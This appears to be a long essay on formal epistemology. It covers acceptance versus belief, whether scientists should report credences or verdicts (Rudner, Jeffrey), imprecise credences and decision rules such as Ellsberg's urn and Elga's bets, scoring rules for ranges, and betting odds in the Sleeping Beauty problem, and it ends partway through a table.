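Cohen and Bratman contrast acceptance with belief, while Wedgwood explains belief itself in terms of what an agent takes for granted. The two approaches are compatible in the building case. One could describe the owner as giving the highest costs a practical credence of 1 for a single decision. He doesn't believe the costs will be that high, because he has no stable disposition to rely on those figures for other purposes. An agent with both practical and theoretical credences should normally report the theoretical ones, since the listener may face a decision for which the agent's simplifications are unsafe. Philosophers have also used acceptance to explain how someone with an imprecise credence can settle on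 a single number for a decision.

### Suspending acceptance while believing

On most accounts of suspended judgment, a person can't suspend judgment about a question while believing an answer to it, or at least can't do so rationally. Flamini describes a kind of suspension without this restriction. By his definition, an agent suspends acceptance about whether p when it deliberately uses neither p nor its negation as a premise in a particular context, whatever it believes about p.

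In his example, Jana is a detective who hates Tex, now a politician, and a hostile press has convinced her that he killed Carson. But she recognises that her politics shouldn't guide the investigation and that she could lose her job if they did. So she assumes neither that Tex is guilty nor that he is innocent, gathers all the relevant evidence, and discovers that Tex's wife killed Carson. This kind of suspension can also be partial. If Jana finds conclusive evidence that clears one suspect, she can take that person's innocence as a premise and leave the other possibilities open.

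Jana's state of mind is not contradictory, because her belief is an opinion about Tex and her suspended acceptance is a decision about how to investigate. Flamini does think she would be practically incoherent if she acted on the belief in the same investigation, for instance by searching only Tex's house. He also denies that suspending acceptance always means inquiring. When Jana visits a friend who thinks the Earth is flat, she may choose not to rely on any view about the Earth's shape to avoid an argument, even though she has no doubts about its shape and isn't investigating it.

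Suspending acceptance kept Jana's belief from affecting the investigation, but it didn't correct the belief. If her superior had asked on the first day how likely Tex was to be guilty, she might have honestly reported a badly founded credence of 0.95. A superior who relied on that report could have made the mistake Jana was careful to avoid. Acting independently of a belief is a good precaution when one distrusts it, but changing the belief is better when that is possible.

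### Rudner and Jeffrey on what scientists should report

Many people with different aims may act on the same scientific result, so it matters whether scientists report what they accept or how confident they are. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is an essential part of science. Because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments in their role as scientists. The threshold rule for answering questions likewise requires more confidence when a mistake would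 be more serious.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and inferred that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine is free from active polio virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and an error would be far more serious for children. Suppose the scientist's credence is 0.99, the gain from using a sound batch is 1, and the loss from using a contaminated one is 999 for children and 9 for monkeys. The physician needs a credence of 0.999 and should refuse the vaccine, while the veterinarian needs only 0.9 and should use it. Announcing that the hypothesis is acceptable may mislead the physician, and rejecting it would deprive the veterinarian of a useful vaccine, but reporting the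 credence of 0.99 lets both decide correctly.

Jeffrey also considered adopting the strictest standard that anyone might need. He objected that, even if one could work out what it was, it would be wrong for everyone whose needs were less strict. The problem is worse for general scientific laws, since people rely on them in many different decisions.

Jeffrey also didn't think that full commitment to an action requires full acceptance of the hypothesis behind it. Someone who steps onto a frozen lake can't adjust the risk to match her confidence, because if the ice breaks she falls all the way in. But suppose she thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad. On Jeffrey's scale, her expectation from trying is 4 − 1 = 3, against 0 for staying on the shore. She should therefore put her whole weight on the ice, even though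 her credence that it will hold is only 0.8.

Jeffrey reads Socrates's defence of inquiry in Plato's *Meno* in the same way. Socrates admits that he isn't fully confident in his argument that inquiry can lead to knowledge, but insists that people will be better for believing they ought to inquire. Jeffrey gives knowledge a utility of 1,000 and calculates that inquiry can be rational even if its chance of producing knowledge is only 0.001. He takes what people call faith in such a case to be commitment to a line of action, not intellectual assent to a thesis. He thus directly defends following a policy without believing that it will succeed, and does so without using the concept of acceptance.

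Rudner had already considered the suggestion that scientists should only determine probabilities. He answered that determining that a hypothesis has probability p is itself accepting the hypothesis that its probability is p, which requires the same value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

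Jeffrey is right about the original hypothesis. When several people will use a result for different purposes, a probability is more useful to them than a verdict based on one person's view of how bad each mistake would be. Rudner's answer also fails if he means that merely having a credence requires accepting a claim about it. A person can be 70% confident of rain without considering whether 70% is the correct figure. And if every credence required accepting such a claim, accepting that claim on strong enough evidence would require a credence in it, which would require accepting a further claim, and so on without end.

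Rudner's argument is stronger when applied to published probabilities. A scientist has to decide when to stop testing, which statistical model to use and how precisely to state the result. These decisions reasonably depend on the consequences of errors and delays. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

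None of this justifies changing a reported credence out of caution. Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.97 that the vaccine is safe but reports 0.9 because a false reassurance would be terrible. A physician who considers an error 19 times as bad as a success is good needs a credence of at least 0.95 to use the vaccine. At 0.97 she should use it, but the reported 0.9 will lead her to refuse it. Her threshold already accounts for the harm an error would do, so lowering the report counts that harm twice.

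### Whether acceptance is only belief plus a calculation of costs

Jeffrey's treatment of the skater suggests an objection to Cohen and Bratman. If credences and utilities already explain why it is reasonable to step onto the ice, a separate attitude of acceptance may be unnecessary. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, makes a similar case against Bratman's examples. The owner with the building project thinks the highest costs are unlikely but possible, and he wants to avoid financial trouble. Another of Bratman's examples is a man who takes a close friend's innocence of a terrible crime for granted when planning a dinner party, but would not do so on a jury. Paglieri replies that the man can have the same opinion about the crime in both settings but different goals, since he wants to be loyal at the dinner and to reach a true verdict on the jury.

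Suppose the owner's credence that the total will exceed his $55,000 is 0.05, that running out of money halfway would cost him $30,000, and that splitting the project adds $1,000 to the cost. Doing everything at once then has an expected loss of 0.05 × $30,000 = $1,500, which is more than the $1,000 for splitting, so he should split the project. He can decide this without assuming that the costs will be at their highest.

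In a case of Mosterín's, an engineer designing a toll bridge assumes unrealistically heavy traffic so that the bridge won't collapse, while the financial manager assumes unrealistically light traffic so that the venture won't lose money. Mosterín notes that one person could do both jobs and accept both assumptions. But here too, a single set of credences about traffic could justify both cautious choices, given how bad a collapse or a bankruptcy would be.

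But the two methods can lead to different decisions. If splitting the building project added $2,000, an owner who did the calculation would do all the work at once, while one who simply assumed the highest costs would still split it and pay $500 more on average. Assuming the highest costs might still be sensible if he had no good way to estimate the probabilities. Mosterín emphasises that people often accept a hypothesis because they lack the time, money or attention to check it.

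Gao describes a case in which it is clearly reasonable to use a theory one believes is false. Mary has twenty seconds to enter an estimate of the fuel needed for a trip to the Moon and back. She believes that Newton's laws are false but accurate enough for the purpose, and she calculates with them because general relativity would take too long. An opponent could say that she is really relying on the belief that Newton's laws give a good approximation here. Gao grants that this belief helps explain why she uses the laws, but points out that the premises in her calculation are the laws themselves, not her belief about their accuracy. Lance (1995) goes further and argues that Bayesian decision theory itself depends on the notion of acceptance, so it can't show that the notion is unnecessary.

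Paglieri ultimately keeps a form of acceptance. On his account, someone who accepts p is disposed to believe p or act on it when certain conditions hold, whereas someone who believes p is ready to act on it under any conditions. This explains why acceptance varies with context, but it makes the standard for belief too strict. Most people believe their car will start tomorrow, even though very few would bet their lives on it.

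The objection shows that credences and utilities can often justify the same choice as an acceptance, but not that agents with limited time can do without accepted premises. The outcome makes little difference to separating reports from actions. Whether the owner assumes the highest costs or works out the expected loss, his credence that the total will exceed $55,000 is still 0.05, and he should report that if asked.

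### Drifting into belief

A more serious problem arises if agents can't keep what they accept apart from what they believe. Pascal's wager relied on people failing to keep the two apart. He argued that the possible rewards make it worth believing in God even if one doubts that God exists. Since people can't believe at will, he recommended taking part in religious life as a way of coming to believe. Gao imagines a woman who accepts God's existence purely because of such a calculation and thinks God doesn't require belief. She goes to church and follows her religion's precepts, and Gao allows that this may eventually cause her to believe.

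Mosterín describes someone who believes p but accepts not-p to test it. If not-p makes many successful predictions, the person may come to believe it. This change can be justified, because someone who changes their mind after a fair test is learning from evidence.

But acting on a premise often affects which evidence an agent looks for. Suppose that Jana, the defence lawyer, begins with a credence of 0.5 in Tex's innocence, and her investigators then find something in his favour. A determined search usually finds something, so suppose that one would succeed for 90% of innocent clients and 75% of guilty ones. By Bayes' theorem her credence should rise only to

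0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75) ≈ 0.55

If she forgets how hard they looked, she may treat the discovery as a fact that came to light by chance. If such facts emerge for 30% of innocent clients and 10% of guilty ones, her credence would rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If she repeats this mistake over several months, she could become nearly certain of a premise she adopted only for the sake of the defence.

Drift is a change from accepting something to believing it, so it doesn't show that acceptance and belief are the same. It does show that the distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, and that an agent can sincerely say it only accepts a premise after it has begun to believe it. One check is to ask the agent for its credence before and after it commits itself, and compare the change with the change in credence of someone who saw the same evidence, knew how it was gathered and had no part in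 the work.

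## The view that credences can stay indeterminate while a separate rule chooses

The lawyer and the building owner could each state a credence in the premise they worked from, but sometimes the evidence doesn't seem to support any particular number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in this evidence favors 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent may then have an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities. On this view, the agent can report its imprecise credence and use a separate rule to decide what to do.

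In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist, gave a tidier example. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning ticket pays $90. You make two choices:

| Choice | Ticket | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 30 |
| First | Black | 0 to 60 |
| Second | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 60 |

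Many people choose red the first time and black or yellow the second time, so that they always know how many balls would win. But no single set of credences makes both choices better than the alternatives. If r, b and y are the credences in the three colours, the first choice requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many experiments have found this pattern, though some suggest that it is rarer than people usually think. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it without imprecise credences. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet may know more than you do or have rigged it. A person who carries that suspicion over to the urn will expect few black balls when offered a bet on black, and few yellow ones when offered a bet on red or yellow. This may well explain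 some people's choices, but it doesn't show whether someone who trusts the experimenter could reasonably choose in the same way.

### Credences as sets of probabilities

On the imprecise view, your credence in red is 1/3 and your credence in black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A set of probability functions represents these credences. The set contains more information than the ranges alone, because every function in it assigns black and yellow probabilities that add up to 2/3. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise credences.

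The philosopher Isaac Levi, who helped develop this view, held that declining to settle on a number may reflect "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant one. He distinguished this from having a precise credence and being unsure what it is. The distinction matters for the urn because someone who was only unsure of their credence would still choose as some precise credence recommends, and no precise credence recommends both popular choices. Levi also required the set of probability functions to include every weighted average of any two members, because each average is a possible way to resolve the conflict between them.

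The statistician Peter Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. In his theory, the ends of a range of credences correspond to buying and selling prices. Someone with a credence of 0.1 to 0.8 in a claim will pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the claim is true, and will sell such a ticket for 80 cents or more. At prices in between, she may do neither. De Finetti, who identified credences with betting prices, assumed that the two prices were the same.

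The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence from its weight. If a coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and you know nothing about a second coin, you have no more reason to expect heads than tails from either. But you have much more evidence about the first coin. Joyce represents your credence in heads as 0.5 for the first coin and as a wide range for the second.

Defenders of precise credences can represent this difference too. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely will have a credence of 1/2 in heads for both coins. One more head would raise it to about 0.505 for the first coin and to 2/3 for the second. But as the encyclopedia notes, this doesn't justify preferring to bet on the first coin now, because both bets have the same expected value.

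### Three rules for choosing

When the probabilities in an agent's set disagree about which option is best, expected utility theory doesn't give a single answer. Three rules extend it:

- The worst-case rule finds the lowest expected utility that any probability in the set gives each option, and chooses the option for which this is highest.
- Levi's E-admissibility permits an option if at least one probability in the set makes it optimal. His full theory adds a second test, which depends on the agent's values.
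- Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. This is the rule that the philosopher Seamus Bradley describes as more permissive and associates with Walley.

Suppose you may take one of four tickets on Ellsberg's urn. Let k be the expected number of black balls, which ranges from 0 to 60 across the probability functions in your set. A ticket that pays $90 on black has an expected value of $k, and one that pays $90 on yellow has an expected value of $(60 − k).

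| Ticket | Expected value | Worst-case rule | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 on black | $0 to $60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $90 on yellow | $0 to $60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $81 on red | $27 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $60 on red | $20 | No | No | No |

The rules disagree about the $81 ticket on red. It has the best worst case, but no probability makes it optimal, because the black and yellow tickets are worth $60 together and so at least one is always worth $30 or more. Maximality still permits the red ticket because neither of the other tickets is always better. Black is worth less than red's $27 when k is below 27, and yellow is worth less when k is above 33.

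If a worst-case chooser had to report one probability for each colour, taking the $81 ticket would always be an action-report mismatch, because no coherent set of three probabilities could justify it. If she instead reports her range of probabilities and her rule, an observer can check that her choice follows from them.

The worst-case rule also requires both of the popular choices in Ellsberg's example. In the first choice, a bet on red is worth $30, while a bet on black may be worth nothing. In the second, a bet on red or yellow may be worth only $30, while a bet on black or yellow is worth $60. E-admissibility and maximality permit these choices but also permit the opposite ones, so they don't explain why anyone would consistently prefer the known odds.

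But the worst-case rule can be absurdly cautious. An agent following it would choose a $1 ticket on red, worth 33 cents, over the $90 ticket on black. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed applying the rule only to the probabilities the agent considers reliable enough. If she could rule out fewer than 10 balls of either colour, the ticket on black would be worth at least $10, and she would choose it over the $1 ticket. She would still choose the $81 ticket on red over the ticket on black.

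### Smets's two levels

Philippe Smets's transferable belief model formally separates belief from choice. An agent's beliefs needn't be probabilities, and the agent converts them to betting probabilities only when it has to decide. The model uses Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's belief functions, which measure how far the evidence supports a claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* explains.

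The agent divides one unit of belief among sets of possibilities. For the urn, it gives 1/3 to {red} and 2/3 to {black, yellow}, and it doesn't divide the second amount any further because nothing in the evidence says how. Its degree of belief in black is therefore 0, although black could receive as much as 2/3. When the agent has to bet, it splits the amount on each set equally among the members of that set. If m(A) is the amount on set A and |A| is the number of possibilities in it, the betting probability of x is

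BetP(x) = Σ m(A)/|A|, summing over the sets A that contain x.

This gives

BetP(red) = (1/3)/1 = 1/3

BetP(black) = (2/3)/2 = 1/3

and likewise 1/3 for yellow. The agent is therefore indifferent between red and black in Ellsberg's first choice. In the second, both tickets have a betting probability of 2/3, so it is indifferent again. Smets's model can represent the difference between known and unknown proportions, but that difference doesn't affect these choices.

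Information that the betting probabilities leave out can affect later bets. If the agent learns that the urn contains no yellow balls, the 2/3 on {black, yellow} moves to {black}. This transfer gives Smets's model its name. The new betting probabilities are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, which is correct for an urn with 30 red balls and 60 black ones. An agent that had stored only its betting probabilities and struck out yellow would be left with 1/2 for each. A Bayesian with credences about how the urn was filled would also get the right answer, so the example supports remembering more than the betting probabilities, but not Smets's model in particular.

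The transfer can also go too far. Suppose that in this three-colour version the agent learns only that the ball just drawn isn't yellow. The same transfer again gives black 2/3, though the urn may still contain many yellow balls. On the imprecise view, the credence in black would range from 0 to 2/3, so Smets's figure is the top of that range.

The conversion also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If it distinguishes pale yellow from dark yellow, black and the two yellows each get 2/9, and the agent now prefers red to black. Smets's agent therefore has good reason to report its beliefs from the first level. If it reported 1/3 for black, a listener couldn't tell whether it had counted 30 black balls or had merely split the remaining probability evenly between black and yellow.

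### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences, because no acceptable rule tells them how to act. He imagines someone who cares only about money and whose credence in a claim H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. She knows that she will be offered two bets in quick succession and will learn nothing about H in between. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. For a probability p of H, the expected values are

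EV(A) = 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

EV(B) = 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

Across her range of credences, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If she applies the worst-case rule to each bet by itself, she refuses both, even though together they would pay her $5 whatever happened. An agent with a precise credence can't refuse both, because it would refuse A only if p were at least 0.6 and B only if p were at most 0.4.

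E-admissibility and maximality permit her to refuse both bets, and Elga thinks this makes them too lax. A stricter rule might require her to bet as if her credence were 0.45, the midpoint of the range, and she would then take both bets. But this rule would also make a ticket that pays $100 if H is true worth exactly $45 to her. Elga asks why her evidence should determine an exact price when it is too vague to determine an exact probability.

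Elga also considers letting the agent's actions narrow her credence. If refusing A changed her range to 0.6 to 0.8, she would go on to accept B. By the same reasoning, someone undecided about the weather would have to become confident of rain if he put on a rain poncho, and confident of dry weather if he chose a suede jacket. Elga rightly rejects this. Choosing a jacket isn't evidence about the weather, and an agent that revised its reports this way would be fitting its beliefs to whatever policy it happened to adopt.

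Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, acknowledges that his argument against the worst-case rule was mistaken. An agent who looks ahead can see that if she accepts A, she will also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone could have an expected loss of $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B as well and end with nothing. Her first decision is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so she accepts A, and she misses out on the $5 only if she considers each bet in isolation.

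The more permissive rules need another remedy, such as applying them to policies for the whole sequence instead of to single bets. "Refuse both" is worse than "accept both" under every probability in her range, so E-admissibility and maximality exclude it. They permit her to accept both bets, only A or only B.

Elga objects that a plan can't bind her. Suppose she plans to take only B, and so refuses A. When B arrives, its possible payoffs are the same as if she had never been offered A, in which case she could have refused B. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, he sees no reason why breaking this one should be irrational. This is a good objection to the claim that she *must* now accept B. But her rule has always permitted her to accept B, so she can carry out her plan without changing her credence or breaking the rule. An agent that habitually carries out such plans will never refuse both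 bets.

Levi foresaw cases like this and accepted that refusing both can be permissible. He thought a rational agent need not use the same probability in two separate decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are incommensurable, since someone who can't rank two careers or two friendships can make a similar series of poor trades. It also says that a lack of good decision rules would not show that imprecise credences misdescribe rational belief. That reply is weaker for anyone who, like Walley, explains the range of probabilities by the bets an agent is willing to make.

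### Acting on one number from the range

*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) develops a proposal by the philosopher Sarah Moss that needs no special decision rule. On her view, an agent with an imprecise credence must *identify with* one precise credence in its range when it acts, and then maximise expected utility as usual. It may identify with a different one later.

In Moss's example, your elderly mother will move in with either you or your sister, and you can't tell where she would be happier. One evening you conclude that it would probably be with you. She would use the local buses, so you refuse to trade five bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. By morning you have changed your mind and expect to be flying to visit her, so you refuse to trade 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. Had you made both trades, you would have gained a ticket. Moss thinks you were still rational,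 because people can reasonably change their minds about a hard question without new evidence. She doubts that anyone can do this between two bets offered in quick succession, which is why refusing both of Elga's bets still looks irrational.

Lennertz treats this state as acceptance. An agent that identifies with a credence of 0.3 in rain accepts, for a particular decision, that the probability of rain is 0.3. Moss replied to one objection that there is no real difference between the credence an agent identifies with and the one it has. Lennertz disagrees, because the imprecise credence stays the same while the accepted number changes. His version is better for reporting, because if you were asked on both days how likely your mother was to be happier with you, you could give the same wide range each time and add which figure you were currently using.

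Sometimes the accepted number should lie outside the agent's set. Suppose complicated evidence makes it either 99% or 1% likely that your team won last night, and you can't work out which. You will win $100 if you guess the result correctly, and for $20 you can first phone a friend who knows it. At either probability, the better guess is worth $99 and phoning is worth only $80, so phoning isn't optimal. But it would be foolish not to phone. Lennertz suggests accepting a probability of 0.5, which makes a guess worth $50. Levi's requirement that the set include all weighted averages also supports phoning, since phoning is optimal at every probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Phoning is also the best option under the worst-case rule.

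Bradley raises a difficulty for Moss. If someone faces Ellsberg's two choices back to back, the popular answers require a low probability for black in the first and a high one in the second. Moss's view would then seem to condemn those answers for the same reason it condemns refusing both of Elga's bets. Lennertz replies that what matters is whether the context changes, not how much time passes. Someone who dislikes unknown odds has a reason to accept, say, 0.2 for black when choosing between red and black, and 0.5 when choosing between the other two tickets. Elga's bets offer no comparable reason to switch.

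This reply makes the popular choices consistent with Lennertz's view but doesn't explain them. The agent picks whichever probability makes the unknown odds look worse, so its dislike of unknown odds determines the choice before it accepts that probability. The worst-case rule describes the same behaviour more directly.

### When learning widens a credence

If credences can be imprecise, new evidence can widen a credence from a single number to a range, an effect called dilation. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a claim X about which you know nothing. He writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. He then paints over the coin's markings and tosses it. Your credence in heads is 1/2 until you see the coin land with X facing up. It landed heads if and only if X is true, so your credence in heads must now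 equal your credence in X, which ranges from 0 to 1. Seeing not-X would have widened it just as much.

White objects that if you know your credence in heads will range from 0 to 1 whatever you see, it should do so already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two outcomes leave you in different states, although the range for heads is the same in both. Every committee member who thought X likely will think heads likely after seeing X and unlikely after seeing not-X, and each member will have responded correctly to what the coin showed.

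Dilation can still make you willing to pay to avoid information. Suppose you can take bet B on heads, winning $15 or losing $10. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50. After you look, its worst-case value is −$10, so under the worst-case rule you refuse it. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look. Elga mentions this as a drawback of the rule that escaped his original argument. You could avoid the payment by deciding in advance to take the bet whatever the coin showed, and keeping to that decision.

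A range can also fail to narrow when it should. Suppose you learn something nine times as likely if H is true as if it is false. A range of 0.1 to 0.8 becomes 0.5 to about 0.97, but a range of 0 to 1 stays the same however much evidence of this kind you get. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1 can lead to reasonable conclusions. An agent that reports "anything from 0 to 1" out of caution may be describing a state that such evidence could never change.

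### Rewarding an honest range

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards an agent for reporting a precise credence honestly. Nothing quite like it exists for ranges. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued scoring rule for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper, meaning that each agent's own credence is its uniquely best report. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem. It shows that the following conditions can't all hold if some rational credences are imprecise:

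- *Extensionality*: the score depends only on the credence and on whether the claim is true.
- *Quantifiability*: the score is a single non-negative number.
- *Continuity*: similar credences receive similar scores.
- *Admissibility*: if one credence is at least as accurate as another whether or not the claim is true, and an agent counts the second as rational, it must count the first as rational too.
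- *Strict immodesty*: a rational agent counts only its own credence as rational.

"Rational" here refers only to accuracy and not to how well the evidence supports the credence.

Extending the Brier score to ranges leaves some people with no reason to prefer an honest report. The score penalizes a precise report of q by (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. Suppose the penalty for reporting "0.1 to 0.8" is 0.36 if the claim is true. A precise report of 0.4 has the same penalty if the claim is true, and a penalty of 0.16 if it is false. If the range's penalty for a false claim is 0.16 or more, someone whose credence is that range can report 0.4 and do at least as well whether or not the claim is true. If it is less than 0.16, someone whose credence is exactly 0.4 does better by reporting the range. Either way, one of the two has no reason to prefer the honest report. Changing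 the 0.36 doesn't help, because some precise report always causes the same problem.

At least one of the assumptions behind this result has to be dropped. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Joyce would give up the demand for a single number, while the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb see the result as another reason to reject imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would themselves drop strict immodesty. They question whether Jules, with a credence of 0.9 in rain, and Jim, with 0.901, must each consider the other irrational. They would require only that an agent count its own credence among the rational ones. A reward designed on this principle wouldn't penalise an honest range, but it might be just as high for some other report, so it couldn't be relied on to make an indifferent agent honest.

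One could instead keep the ordinary Brier score and ask for a single number. Suppose a worst-case chooser must report a probability for each colour in Ellsberg's urn, considering each colour separately. For red she reports 1/3. For black, a report of 1/2 has an expected penalty of 0.25 whatever the true proportion. A lower report would do worse if there were 60 black balls, and a higher one would do worse if there were none, so she reports 1/2. She reports 1/2 for yellow for the same reason. Her three probabilities add up to 4/3, and she rates black as more likely than red although she would rather bet on red.

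As with Elga's bets, she does better by considering the decisions together. If she reports 1/3 for both black and yellow, her total expected penalty is 4/9 whatever the proportion, compared with 1/2 for her original reports. Her numbers are then coherent, but she reports the same number for black as for red, so a reader couldn't tell that she knew how many balls were red and had no idea how many were black.

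## Cases in which fair betting odds and credences come apart

An agent with an imprecise credence may have to bet at odds that imply a precise credence it doesn't have. Some philosophers think an agent's fair betting odds can also differ from its credence when the credence is precise and the agent cares only about its expected winnings. Their main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga brought to wide attention in 2000.

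On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday and the experiment ends. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence be that the coin landed tails?

Halfers answer 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders, named for their credence of 1/3 in heads, answer 2/3, because two thirds of the wakings would follow tails if the researchers repeated the experiment many times.

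Elga had a better argument for thirding, which *The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2010) restates. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the researchers might not even have tossed the coin yet. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are equally probable, at 1/3 each. David Lewis, a halfer, gave these three possibilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. On learning that it was Monday, his Beauty would raise her credence in heads to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is hard to accept for a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. Other halfers keep the credence at 1/2 even then, but they have to give up the usual rule for updating on evidence.

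Now suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay x for a ticket that returns $1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she ends up with one losing ticket after heads and two winning tickets after tails. She breaks even when

½ · 2(1 − x) = ½ · x

which gives x = 2/3. A halfer can accept this calculation, because the only probability in it is the coin's 1/2. The ice-cream seller who valued a dollar twice as much in the rain would also pay 2/3 for a bet on rain if his credence in it were 1/2. For him the prize is worth more when he wins, and Beauty wins it twice.

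### From the odds to a credence

*Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) argues that these odds show what Beauty should believe. Suppose her credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday and at each waking, and she bets accordingly. On Sunday, a bookie can then offer her an even bet on tails, followed by a smaller even bet on heads each time she wakes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
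| Monday's bet on heads | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet on heads | No bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Hitchcock has the bookie sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same drug, so that he knows no more than she does. Beauty can avoid a guaranteed loss only if she bets on waking as if her credence in heads were 1/3, and Hitchcock concludes that her credence should be 1/3.

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb (2006) accept the odds but reject the conclusion in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*. In one of their cases, a fair coin has landed and someone offers you a bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, a trickster has replaced everyone's notes with perfect forgeries. You can't tell the forgeries from real notes, so the offer gives you no reason to change your credence of 1/2 in heads. But you should refuse the bet at any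 odds, since you can only lose real money or win fake money.

Another of Bradley and Leitgeb's cases is closer to Beauty's. After tails, you get two real offers of an even bet on heads. After heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, in an unknown order. An offer you seem to receive is equally likely to be the first after tails, the second after tails, the real one after heads or the hallucinated one after heads. With a stake of s, accepting loses s in both tails cases, wins s if the coin landed heads and the offer is real, and does nothing if the offer is hallucinated, so its expected value is −s/4. Again you should refuse, though your credence in heads is still 1/2. They think Beauty's situation is the same, except that she sleeps through the missing bet instead of hallucinating it. In all these cases, the size or existence of the bet depends on how the coin landed, and the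 agent can't detect this.

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, find this criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing, but they have other doubts about his argument and replace it with a new one. Their bookie tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the second bet, so she makes the same number of bets however the coin lands. On Sunday, she sells him a ticket for $30 that pays $60 if the coin lands heads. When she learns that it is Monday, Lewis's version of Beauty has a credence of 2/3 in heads and will buy the ticket back for $40, so she is certain to lose $10. Bradley and Leitgeb's objection doesn't apply to this argument, but the argument works only against halfers who follow Lewis. Those who stay at 1/2 on learning that it is Monday will buy the ticket back for $30 and lose nothing.

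Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish the hallucination case from Sleeping Beauty by whether the offer might be imaginary. In the hallucination case, three of the four explanations for an apparent offer involve a real bet, and the coin landed heads in only one of those three. Your credence in heads *given that the bet is real* is therefore 1/3, which matches your fair odds. The bet is mis-specified because it appears to be a bet on heads but doesn't count if the offer is imaginary. An observer who describes it correctly can still work out your credence from your odds. In Sleeping Beauty, every offer is real, and the coin affects only how many offers Beauty gets. Whether that number should matter to her when she considers a single offer depends on her decision theory.

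### Credences combined with decision theories

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one should expect to happen given that one performs it. The two usually agree, but Beauty's choice on one day is evidence about her choice on the other without causing it. An evidential decision theorist who buys a ticket now will assume that, if the coin landed tails, she also buys one at the other waking, so her stakes are twice as high after tails.

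This gives four possible prices for the ticket that returns $1 on tails:

| Credence in tails | Decision theory | Highest price she will pay | Can a bookie guarantee a profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Causal | 2/3 | No |
| 1/2 | Evidential | 2/3 | No |
| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 | Yes |
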